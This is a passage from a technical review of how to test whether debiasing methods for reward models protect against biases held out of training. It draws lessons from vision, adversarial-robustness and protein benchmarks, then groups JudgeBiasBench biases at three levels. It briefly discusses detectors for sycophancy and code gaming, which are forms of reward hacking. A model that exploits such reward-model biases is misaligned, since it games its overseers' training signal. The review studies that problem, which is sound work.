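This would settle the earlier dispute over excess detail, where the preference for unneeded facts fell from 70 to 55 percent. If a plain length correction lowered that preference to 56 percent, the second evaluator would be right that the improvement came from discounting length. If it lowered it only to 69 percent, the first evaluator would have good reason to call excess detail a new bias and to credit the method with most of the improvement.

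The most serious objection is that the result depends on which narrow correction the evaluator chooses. In the earlier example with equal weights on length and detail, subtracting the length term left the response to detail unchanged, while removing a direction computed from verbose rewrites cut it by 88 percent. Detail would therefore count as a new bias under the first correction and a relabeled variant under the second, although both are meant to remove only the length bias.

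The fairest narrow correction to use as a baseline is usually ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples that the method uses. If those examples contain unneeded facts as well as extra words, the baseline will pick up the same accidental information, so the comparison will measure only what the method adds. A token penalty would be too weak a baseline here because it can't learn from the examples.

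The test could also become circular again if the evaluator kept replacing the baseline with a stronger one. A strong enough "narrow" correction would match the method, so no result would count as a success. The evaluator can prevent this by choosing the baseline before seeing the method's results and giving the baseline no information beyond the named biases. Novelty is then defined relative to a stated baseline, which is a weaker claim than novelty in general, but other researchers can check it.

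The two corrections should also reduce the trained bias by the same amount, since a stronger correction is likely to have larger side effects. ODIN, a narrow correction for length, removed 55 percent of the added sycophancy, while the length detector removed 84 percent. But the detector also brought answers down to 162 tokens, while ODIN left them at 198, so some of the detector's advantage on sycophancy may come from its stronger correction for length.

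A narrow correction that leaves the withheld bias unchanged is also ambiguous. The two biases may be unrelated, or the withheld one may be absent from this reward model or too hard to remove with this technique. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator can apply the same technique directly to the withheld bias and compare the two reductions:

$$\text{transfer ratio}(T\to w)=\frac{\Delta_{n_T}(w)}{\Delta_{n_w}(w)},$$

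where $n_T$ is the narrow correction trained on $T$ and $n_w$ is the same technique trained on $w$. A ratio near 0 supports separate families and a ratio near 1 supports a single one. If the direct correction fails as well, the ratio is meaningless and the bias is unsuitable for the test.

These ratios can differ by direction. In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, the detector trained on code gaming achieved 52 percent of the sycophancy detector's reduction in sycophancy, while the sycophancy detector achieved only 31 percent of the code detector's reduction in code gaming. Although much of this transfer was probably unspecific, the difference means that withholding code gaming from a method trained on sycophancy could be a harder test than the reverse. An evaluator should therefore measure the ratio in the direction that the held-out test will use.

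## How other fields decide that a withheld category is new

Comparing a method with a narrow correction requires extra training runs, so an evaluator would like a way to spot relabeled variants in advance that takes less compute. Researchers who work on images, proteins and text have needed the same thing, and several changed their tests after finding that the categories they had withheld were not new.

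### Unseen classes in the pretraining data

The simplest case is zero-shot recognition, in which a program must recognize kinds of objects without training images of them. It relies instead on descriptions, such as a list of attributes that includes stripes and hooves for a zebra. To process the images, researchers usually start with a network already trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

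*Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian et al., 2017) compared those 1,000 ImageNet classes with the "unseen" classes in the standard tests. Six of the ten unseen classes in Animals with Attributes were among the 1,000, including leopard, pig and hippopotamus. So were seven of the 12 in aPY, a smaller set of animals and objects, but only one of the 50 in a set of bird species.

They then divided the data again so that no test class was among the 1,000. Across 13 methods, average accuracy on Animals with Attributes fell from 70 to 53 percent. The ranking also changed. A method called SAE fell from first place, at 80.6 percent, to ninth, at 53.0 percent. On the birds, where there was little overlap to remove, the average fell by less than one point.

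The new test classes may also be harder or easier than the old ones, so these drops don't measure the effect of overlap alone. On aPY, nine of the 13 methods did better after the change, even though more than half of the old test classes had been in ImageNet. A test of novelty should therefore compare categories of similar difficulty.

Xian and colleagues also grouped test classes by their distance from the 1,000 training classes in ImageNet's hierarchy of word meanings. The best method got 9.3 percent right on classes two steps away and 2.3 percent on classes three steps away. But the more distant group had 7,678 classes and the nearer group had 1,509, so a random guess was about a fifth as likely to be right. The drop is therefore weak evidence that distance itself made the task harder.

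For videos of human actions, *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (2021) goes beyond matching names by also removing classes that look too similar to a pretraining class or are too close to one in meaning.

Evaluators of reward models should likewise check everything that shaped the model, including its preference data and any earlier debiasing. They should check whether any of that training taught the reward model to discount the withheld feature. Requiring the feature to be completely absent would be too strict, because the underlying language model has almost certainly read about flattery and padding. Matching names also works less well for biases than for animals. A leopard is the same animal in both data sets, but BiasScope's comparison of names and definitions failed to filter out four variants of length.

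### Distance between training and test corruptions

Image corruptions are more like biases, because two with different names can have similar effects. The benchmark ImageNet-C tests classifiers on 15 corruptions, including blur, noise, fog and compression. Developers prepare for such tests by training on randomly altered images, a method called augmentation, and by convention they leave out the benchmark's own corruptions.

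Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that this precaution is not enough. They trained classifiers without motion blur and tested them on it. Training with geometric changes, such as shifting the image, helped considerably, while training with color changes did not. The augmentation overlaid several altered copies of each picture, and overlaid shifted copies look like blur, so motion blur was in effect a variant of the shifts.

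To measure this resemblance, Mintun and colleagues used the last hidden layer of a classifier trained with only standard augmentation. If $h(x)$ is that layer's activations for image $x$, an alteration $t$ is represented by the average change it causes:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(t(x))-h(x)\big].$$

For a sample $A$ of training alterations and a test corruption with random variations $c$, the distance is

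$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|.$$

The formula uses the closest training alteration instead of the average one because a few similar examples can be enough to keep the error low. When the training images had a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the error on impulse noise stayed low until impulse noise was almost absent from the mixture. The distance between averages rose steadily as the share of impulse noise fell, so it did not predict the error. Across 512 augmentation schemes, $d$ had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the error on 12 of the 15 corruptions.

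Mintun and colleagues then created 30 new corruptions and selected ten that were far from those in ImageNet-C. They kept the average error of a classifier with standard training about the same as on ImageNet-C, so that the new test would not simply be harder. The table shows how many percentage points each augmentation method took off that classifier's error.

| Method | Reduction on ImageNet-C | Reduction on dissimilar corruptions | Share of the gain that remained |
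|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to patches of an image, and AugMix, which combines several simple alterations, looked equally good on ImageNet-C, but only AugMix kept most of its advantage on a new set of ten corruptions. The new results also depended on which corruptions were included. Without two of the ten, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have been almost no better than standard training.

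An evaluator could use the same distance for reward models. The vector $f(t)$ is a difference between average activations, much like the length probe of Fein and colleagues. The evaluator would compute $f(t)$ for each kind of edit in a method's training data and find the kind closest to the withheld bias. Using the smallest of these distances would help catch a length data set in which only a few edits add unneeded facts.

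But adding facts to an answer may change its quality and so distort the distance, whereas blurring a photograph doesn't change what it shows. Even with images, the measure predicted errors poorly for changes in brightness, and it put one kind of noise far from impulse noise although the two are similar in concept. Before using such a distance to choose families, an evaluator would have to show that it predicts transfer between reward model biases.

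### When the training data grow

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) give another reason ImageNet-C has since become less useful. Newer classifiers learn from huge collections of web images, which already include blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. They propose six artificial distortions instead, such as rebuilding an image from small tiles of other images.

Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that these distortions are newer. First, a search of the web collection LAION easily turned up images like those in ImageNet-C. Second, classifiers did worse on the new distortions. Third, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the features of two image collections differ, was about 70 between LAION and the new images and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

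The accuracy results are weak evidence of novelty because Li and colleagues set the strongest distortions so that either people or a standard classifier would do no better than chance. The FID compares whole collections, so it can miss a small number of similar training images, as can the distance between averages in the experiment with impulse noise.

They also checked that the new test was solvable. Training one classifier on the distortions themselves raised its accuracy from 25 to 67 percent on images covered with stickers and from 51 to 94 percent on images broken into vertical lines. In a held-out bias test, the direct correction in the transfer ratio serves as this check.

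Finding similar examples in the training data doesn't prove that a model depends on them. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) tested this on CLIP, a model that learns from web images and their captions. Removing the training images that were more similar to the test images than ImageNet's training images were barely changed CLIP's performance. A follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), trained CLIP only on natural images, and its performance on renditions such as sketches dropped noticeably.

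The two results are compatible because removing the closest images can leave many others in the same style. For reward models, this is a reason to withhold a whole family of biases instead of deleting only the training examples that most resemble the test examples.

### Attacks that a defense has not met

An adversarial attack alters an image to make a classifier fail. The usual defense is to train on attacked images, and researchers often tested it only on the type of attack used in training. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun et al., 2019) measured how well such training carried over to other types. Three of its five types limit the changes to the pixels: $L_\infty$ limits the largest single change, $L_1$ the sum of the changes, and $L_2$ the square root of the sum of their squares. Of the other two, elastic attacks warp the image and JPEG attacks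 alter its compressed JPEG form.

They trained classifiers against each type at several strengths and tested them on 32 attacks covering all five types. This produced a complete transfer table, which is missing for the five biases of Bharadwaj and colleagues. Training against strong elastic attacks generally improved accuracy on those attacks but reduced it on every other type.

In a second paper that year, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang and colleagues proposed a standard test with six attacks that developers should not train on: $L_1$, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and a patterned noise called Gabor noise. The score for attack $A$ is

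$$\text{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

Here $\text{Acc}$ is the classifier's accuracy under attack at strength $\varepsilon_k$, and $\text{ATA}$ is the best accuracy achieved by training directly against $A$. A score of 100 means the classifier does as well as one trained against that attack. Using six strengths matters because one classifier trained against $L_2$ seemed to resist weak elastic attacks but failed against strong ones.

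| Training | Score on $L_\infty$ | Average score on the six withheld attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $L_\infty$, strength 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $L_\infty$, strength 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| $L_2$, strength 2,400 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ together | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Making the $L_\infty$ training stronger raised the score on the $L_\infty$ attack by 17 points but lowered the average on withheld attacks by about five. Training against two attacks took twice the computing power of $L_2$ training, and its withheld average was only 0.2 points higher. Reward model evaluations should likewise test each method at several strengths, since the setting that best removes a trained bias may transfer poorly to withheld ones.

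The average can also hide near-total failure on one type of attack. AugMix raised it from 13.2 to 23.2 without any adversarial training, yet the score on JPEG attacks stayed at 1.8. $L_1$ is also a doubtful test of novelty for a classifier trained against $L_2$, because the two differ only in how they add up the pixel changes. Theory offers little help in choosing attacks. *Position* (2024), a paper on defenses against multiple attacks, notes that researchers still understand little about which other attacks a given defense will resist.

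The transfer ratio already divides by the result of direct training, but setting the strengths would be harder for biases than for attacks. An attacker can raise the numerical limit on changes to an image in small steps, and the image still shows the same object unless the limit is too large. Flattery and length have no common scale, and enough of either makes an answer worse. An evaluator can still vary the strength within each bias, for example by adding one, two or three compliments.

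### Families, superfamilies and folds

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and many proteins are related. If researchers choose test proteins at random, many will have close relatives in the training data. Rao, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Protein Transfer Learning with TAPE*, trained models to predict amino acids from the rest of the chain. The best model was right 45 percent of the time on randomly withheld proteins but only 30 percent of the time on proteins from entirely withheld families.

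One common safeguard is a limit on sequence identity, the percentage of amino acids that match exactly when two protein sequences are lined up. For one of their tasks, Rao and colleagues allowed no more than 25 percent identity between training and test proteins. They also filtered the data for an additional training stage by identity, which removed 75 percent of that data. But proteins with very different sequences can have similar shapes, so a limit on identity does not guarantee that the test proteins have new structures.

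The remote homology task in TAPE therefore withholds groups at different levels. Its classification groups close relatives into families, related families into superfamilies, and superfamilies with the same general shape into folds. The model has to assign each protein to one of 1,195 folds. The table compares the best model, which was pretrained on about 31 million unlabeled protein sequences, with the same type of model without pretraining.

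| Test set | What is new to the model | Accuracy with pretraining | Accuracy without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Proteins from known families | 92% | 68% |
| Superfamily | Families from known superfamilies | 43% | 13% |
| Fold | Superfamilies from known folds | 26% | 12% |

The same model can score very well or poorly depending on the level of the test. Most of the drop comes at the first step, when whole families are new. Pretraining adds 24 points on the family test, 30 on the superfamily test and 14 on the fold test. These results may be somewhat inflated, because the unlabeled sequences could have included relatives of the test proteins.

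An evaluator of reward models could borrow the idea of reporting results at several levels. A method that works on new versions of a known bias but fails on a broader withheld group has generalized only narrowly. Reporting both results is more informative than arguing for a single boundary between families.

But the protein levels have a basis that bias levels lack. Biologists group proteins into families and superfamilies by common descent and into folds by shape, and they can do so without using the model they want to test. Biases have no common descent. An evaluator could group a preference for invented citations with other appeals to authority, other signs of confidence or other kinds of added detail, and each choice would give a different hierarchy. A drop in performance at the broader level would not prove the hierarchy right, since the broader group might contain harder biases.

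### Leaving out one category of biased text

One test of a bias detector for text shows how a system can succeed on a withheld category without recognizing it. In *The "10th Juror"*, Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that looks for prejudice in Dutch government documents. Nine "jurors" examine a sentence. Each is a language model with instructions for one category, such as disability, migration or religion. Another language model, the judge, decides doubtful cases.

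Miao and colleagues removed one juror at a time, along with its list of warning terms, and tested the rest of the system on the missing category. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of flagged sentences that are biased with the share of biased sentences that the system flags. F1 averaged 0.807 and ranged from 0.782 for education and class to 0.831 for gender.

Miao and colleagues explain that the remaining jurors often noticed broad negative framing without identifying the withheld category, so this result may not show successful generalization to nine new categories. When they added a step that names the affected group and creates a temporary juror for it, the average F1 rose to 0.875. In 85 percent of cases, the named group matched the withheld category more closely than it matched any other category.

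The categories may also have been less fully withheld than the design suggests. All the jurors used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had presumably learned about these prejudices in training. The system also looks up reference material for each sentence, which includes notes on the benchmark's categories, and Miao and colleagues mention removing only the juror and its list. In a separate experiment, a single prompt with similar reference material and no separate jurors scored 0.812 on the full test set, so the eight remaining jurors may have contributed little to the 0.807.

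Another experiment kept the categories the same but replaced biased terms with unfamiliar expressions. The F1 of two smaller Dutch classifiers fell from 0.81 to 0.55 and 0.50, while the full system's fell only from 0.88 to 0.85. New wording for a known category can therefore greatly lower some models' scores, so a low score on a withheld category does not prove that the category is new.

Reward models could rely on a similarly general signal. Training against several biases might teach a reward model to mark down any answer that seems manipulative or padded, which would reduce many withheld biases at once. That could be useful, but it could also penalize good answers. Evaluators can check for this by again including pairs in which the better answer has the cue, such as deserved praise or a long explanation that the user requested. These controls matter more for reward models than for the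 Dutch system because a reward model returns only a score, while researchers can ask a language model which group a sentence targets.

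## The same biases divided at three levels

Protein researchers report results at several levels because a single score can hide how far a model generalizes. JudgeBiasBench, the benchmark from *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, has nine bias types that apply to reward models, and an evaluator can divide these at several levels too. The table divides them by cue (nine groups), by what the cue suggests about the answer or its author (seven), and by the benchmark's own categories (two).

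| Benchmark's category | What the cue suggests | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Superficial quality | Effort and coverage | Length |
| Superficial quality | Expertise | Authority, concreteness |
| Superficial quality | Order | Beauty |
| Superficial quality | Certainty | Assertiveness |
| Superficial quality | Approval of the user | Sycophancy |
| Superficial quality | Good mood | Sentiment |
| Diversity | Identity | Gender, race |

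The middle level is one defensible way to divide the biases, but it is not established. It merges only two pairs, and the case for merging each is weaker than it looks.

### Which mergers the evidence supports

Authority and concreteness are merged because citations, figures and technical terms all suggest expertise, and because the OffsetBias definition of concreteness includes citations. Reward models susceptible to one also tend to be susceptible to the other, with a rank correlation of 0.82 across the seven models tested. But the highest of the 36 correlations between types, 0.94, is between sentiment (such as an excited tone) and beauty (such as a bold heading), which are clearly different biases. The merger is therefore based mainly on the definitions.

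Concreteness could also join length, since specifics are a kind of detail, but the evidence conflicts. The experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that judges reward longer answers largely for the information in them. However, of the two reward models compared earlier, Llama is more susceptible to length, while GRM is more susceptible to authority and, by a small margin, to concreteness. This comparison slightly favors grouping concreteness with authority.

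Merging all three would be harder to justify, because length and authority have a rank correlation of only 0.43. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence from LLM judges that score answers from 1 to 10. The study added favorable and unfavorable versions of seven kinds of cue to answers from nine benchmarks. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the unfavorable verbosity cue lowered scores by 0.78 points on CommonsenseQA and 0.51 on the medical questions of PubMedQA. The authority cue had its larger effect on PubMedQA, lowering scores by 1.25 points there and 0.42 on CommonsenseQA. If both cues triggered the same response, they should lower scores most on the same kinds of question.

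The gender and race biases are merged only because of how they are defined. Their rank correlation of 0.86 is no higher than the one between gender and length. Both tests also put a statement about the author before the better answer, so a reward model that penalizes any irrelevant opening would appear to have both biases. Testing with a neutral opening, such as "I am writing this on a Tuesday", would show how much of the effect is due to identity.

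Of the types that the middle level separates, the evidence is strongest for separating length from beauty, because the Llama and GRM models differ on them by large amounts in opposite directions. Assertiveness and sycophancy have a rank correlation of only 0.14, which supports separating them, but phrases such as "You are absolutely correct" contain both cues. Sentiment has its own group mostly because there is little evidence about where else it might belong.

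The evidence conflicts most over whether length and sycophancy are separate biases. Beigi and colleagues found that corrections for each transferred to the other, and Lamparth and colleagues note that the two exploits occupied nearly the same regions of the reward model's representation space. But their own experiments with a length penalty and Reddit posts suggest that the biases are separate. The middle level treats them as separate, but anyone who reports a gain on sycophancy after training against length should mention the conflicting evidence.

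At the top level, the length and beauty results contradict the idea that superficial quality is a single bias, but the types may still have something in common. Xu and colleagues computed a direction in the judge's activations for each type of bias and added it to the activations to change the scores. Substituting another type's direction moved the scores 40 to 50 percent as much, which was still 2.8 to 4.5 times more than a random direction of the same size. This supports the idea of levels but doesn't identify which types to merge, and it comes from prompted judges instead of reward models. The top level is best used as a strict standard for novelty, since it counts a bias as new only if it is unrelated to the surface of the answer.

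### A method trained against length and authority

Suppose a developer trains a method against length and authority biases and tests it on the other seven types. The table shows where a gain would count as protection against a new bias, provided it is larger than the gain from correcting only for length and authority.

| Withheld type | By cue | By what the cue suggests | By category |
|---|---|---|---|
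| Concreteness | New | Not new | Not new |
| Beauty | New | New | Not new |
| Assertiveness | New | New | Not new |
| Sycophancy | New | New, but disputed | Not new |
| Sentiment | New | New | Not new |
| Gender | New | New | New |
| Race | New | New, same family as gender | New, same family as gender |

Concreteness is the only type whose status changes between the first two levels. There is a dispute over which of two other types it should be grouped with, but the choice doesn't affect its status here because the method was trained on both. If the developer had trained against length alone, concreteness would count as new under one grouping but not the other.

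Gender and race may not be the strongest tests, even though they are new at every level. Their cue is in the better answer, so a loss on them would suggest that the method had learned to mark down anything added to an answer. A gain could mean that the reward model had become less sensitive to irrelevant openings, which may have little to do with identity.

### How the division changes the strength of a claim

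The number of families also limits what a perfect result can show. Suppose a method helps a share $p$ of all bias families, and an evaluator tests it on $n$ families drawn independently at random. The probability that it helps all of them is $p^n$. The one-sided 95 percent lower bound is the value of $p$ at which this result would occur only 5 percent of the time:

$$p_L^{\,n}=0.05,\qquad p_L=0.05^{1/n}.$$

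For 12 families,

$$p_L=0.05^{1/12}=0.78,$$

and for four families,

$$p_L=0.05^{1/4}=0.47.$$

Success on 12 families out of 12 supports the claim that the method helps at least 78 percent of families, while success on four out of four supports only 47 percent. Four out of four also doesn't rule out luck at the usual 5 percent threshold, because a useless method whose results go up or down at random will improve on all four families one time in 16.

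Now suppose that the 12 types are really four families of three, and that the types within a family always succeed or fail together. Twelve successes then require only four independent ones:

$$P(\text{12 successes})=p^4.$$

The correct lower bound is therefore 47 percent, even though the results list 12 successes. An evaluator who reported 78 percent would be far too confident, because a method that helps exactly 78 percent of families would pass all 12 tests with probability $0.78^4$, or 37 percent, rather than 5 percent.

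Types within a family probably agree often but not always. Let $c$ be the probability that all three types in a family share a single outcome, and suppose that their outcomes are otherwise independent. The bound then solves

$$\big(c\,p+(1-c)\,p^3\big)^4=0.05.$$

With $c=0.5$, it is 66 percent. Splitting families into more types adds some information if the types can disagree, but less than you would expect from the number of types.

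In the example, a method that improves on everything it was not trained on has seven successes if the biases are divided by cue, five if they are divided by what the cue suggests, and one if they are divided by category. The lower bounds on its success rate are 65, 55 and 5 percent, respectively. A single failure also matters a good deal with so few families. Six successes out of seven give a lower bound of 48 percent, compared with 65 percent for seven out of seven.

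The assumption of independent random sampling is doubtful because nobody has a list of all bias families to draw from. Researchers test biases that other researchers have described and that a language model can easily write into an answer, and developers of debiasing methods know these biases too. But a claim about unnamed biases is mainly about biases outside this group. The formula also treats each success as certain, although a small gain on 300 pairs may be noise. The 78 percent figure therefore assumes favorable conditions, and a real set of 12 biases will usually support a lower one.

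### What a report should contain

Four requirements follow for anyone who claims that a method protects against biases nobody named.

**The division should be fixed before training.** Otherwise, in the example, an evaluator who had already seen a gain on concreteness could choose the level at which it counts. The developer should publish the families, the reasons for each merger, the smallest gain that will count as a success, and the reward model's original preference for each cue. For a disputed merger, such as length with sycophancy, the developer need only state in advance how the other choice would change the conclusion.

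The report should give a figure for each type and for each larger group, because averages also depend on how the biases are divided. Averaged over all nine types, the Llama and GRM models look equally biased, with cues overturning 23.3 and 23.0 percent of their correct verdicts. Weighting the two categories equally changes the figures to 28.5 and 22.7 percent, because gender and race then make up half of the average instead of about a fifth.

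**Off-target changes in the test items.** For each withheld type, the evaluator should report how much the two answers differ in every trained feature, which here means word count and number of citations. JudgeBiasBench applies its length limit before the rewriting, so the evaluator has to measure length again afterward. The evaluator should also report how often the intended cue is present. Two annotators checked samples from JudgeBiasBench and found the cue in 13 of 16 sycophancy items. In the separate training data, they found it in 10 of 14 concreteness examples.

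Measuring the gain over a narrow correction requires a baseline that works on the trained biases, since beating a weak one means little. The length probe from Fein and colleagues could serve as part of this baseline. On held-out GSM8K problems, it cut the average size of the within-prompt correlation between score and length from 0.076 to 0.007. The average accuracy of the answers that the reward models selected rose slightly, from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. But the probe had mixed effects on other data, so the evaluator should confirm that it works on the chosen test set. The baseline would also need a correction for authority bias.

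These requirements concern whether the withheld bias was new. To show whether a correction improves the optimized policy, Lamparth and colleagues recommend that developers optimize at least two different starting policies, measure the effects on length, confidence and sycophancy, and report any change in the scale of the scores. A claim that a method makes policies safer from unnamed biases needs both kinds of evidence. Of the 30 works they surveyed, only RRM, Crome and a 2026 method called GPRL report any off-target feature of the optimized policy. All three report length, and Crome also reports refusals.

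### How recent papers compare

No debiasing paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to meet all four requirements, although several meet one or two. The table compares four papers that come fairly close on at least one point.

| Work | Division fixed in advance | Results by level | Off-target changes in test items | Gain over a narrow correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Making Bias Non-Predictive* | One bias trained, three withheld | By type, with closer and more distant types | Few, since cues are outside the answers | Can be calculated |
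| *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* | Types fixed, none withheld | Training results averaged | Length limited before editing | Can be calculated for trained types |
| BiasReducer | Attributes fixed, no family strictly withheld | Average over seven types | Measured inside the model, not in the answers | Average only |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Five features fixed, none withheld | By type | Length controlled for vagueness | The method is itself a narrow correction |

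*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work, and it comes from a different team than the one that developed causal reward modeling. Its method, Epistemic Independence Training (EIT), applies to language models that choose between two answers, so the results may not carry over to reward models. During reinforcement learning, each question comes with a claim such as "90% of people choose this option". The claim is right half the time, so following it gives no advantage, and the model loses reward whenever it follows the claim to a wrong answer.

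Wang and colleagues trained only on these majority claims. They tested appeals to authority and irrelevant distractions as related biases, and answer position as a more distant one. They also fine-tuned the same model on the same kind of biased examples, which serves as a narrow correction. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-4B on 246 validation questions, with the social cues pointing to the wrong answer. The last column gives the difference in accuracy between questions where the correct answer comes first and those where it comes second.

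| Training | No cue | Majority claim | Authority | Distraction | Position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 63.3% | 60.5% | 45.9% | 51.3 points |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.4% | 72.4% | 60.2% | 75.2% | 0 points |
| EIT | 80.8% | 68.7% | 74.0% | 73.9% | 24.8 points |

EIT improved on all three withheld biases, but it clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning only on authority. Fine-tuning did as well on distraction and removed the position gap completely. As in the test by Yin and colleagues, authority is the withheld bias most like the trained one. At a level that puts those two biases in the same family, EIT would show no gain over fine-tuning on a new bias.

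Even the gain on authority may come from higher accuracy overall rather than resistance to the cue. EIT raised accuracy without any cue by almost 15 points, but the misleading appeal to authority lowered accuracy by 6.8 points after training, compared with 5.7 before. The share of choices that stayed the same when the cue appeared rose from 55 to 67 percent, but a more accurate model will also switch answers less often.

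*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* tests its proposed loss function against a fair baseline, ordinary training with biased examples added. That baseline produced the large improvement described earlier, to 14.4 percent of verdicts overturned. The proposed loss function, which compares the good answer with several bad ones at once, cut the share only a little further, to 12.2 percent. About nine tenths of the total improvement therefore came from the examples. Because the training covered every tested type of bias, neither figure measures performance on a withheld bias.

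Liu and colleagues named seven attributes in advance for BiasReducer and tested it on the seven superficial quality types. Length, beauty, assertiveness and sycophancy have direct counterparts among the attributes. Concreteness is close to verbosity and sentiment overlaps with exclamation marks, but authority has no close counterpart. BiasReducer raised accuracy by an average of 6.9 points, compared with 3.5 points for fine-tuning on pairs built around the same attributes. Separate results for authority would show whether any of the difference came from a bias that nobody had named. By a strict definition, no family was withheld, because the method chose its edits separately for each test type after processing the test answers and their scores, though not the correct choices.

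Bharadwaj and colleagues could turn one of their experiments into a held-out test with little extra work. They trained a model on pooled examples for length, jargon and vagueness. The share of pairs in which the model preferred the version with more of the feature fell to 45.2 percent for length, about 23 percent for jargon and 38.5 percent for vagueness, much closer to people's choices. Leaving each feature out of the pool in turn and testing on it would give three held-out results, which they could compare with the models trained on a single feature.

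Other papers include useful controls for related problems. *RewardExplainer* (2026) fine-tunes reward models against exploits that it first identifies from a sample of 50 pairs, and compares the result with fine-tuning on an equal amount of general preference data. This separates the effect of targeted training from that of additional training, but it doesn't measure how much a narrow correction transfers to biases it doesn't target. *Patterning in Practice* reweights training pairs to reduce style biases, and reports a gain of 14.2 points on the hard comparisons of RM-Bench but a loss on safety questions. It traces the loss to a small class of training pairs and confirms the cause with an ablation. Shinoda and colleagues report separate results for pairs in which a bias would favor the right answer and pairs in which it would favor the wrong one. This breakdown shows that two existing length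 corrections often gained accuracy on the second kind of pair by losing it on the first.
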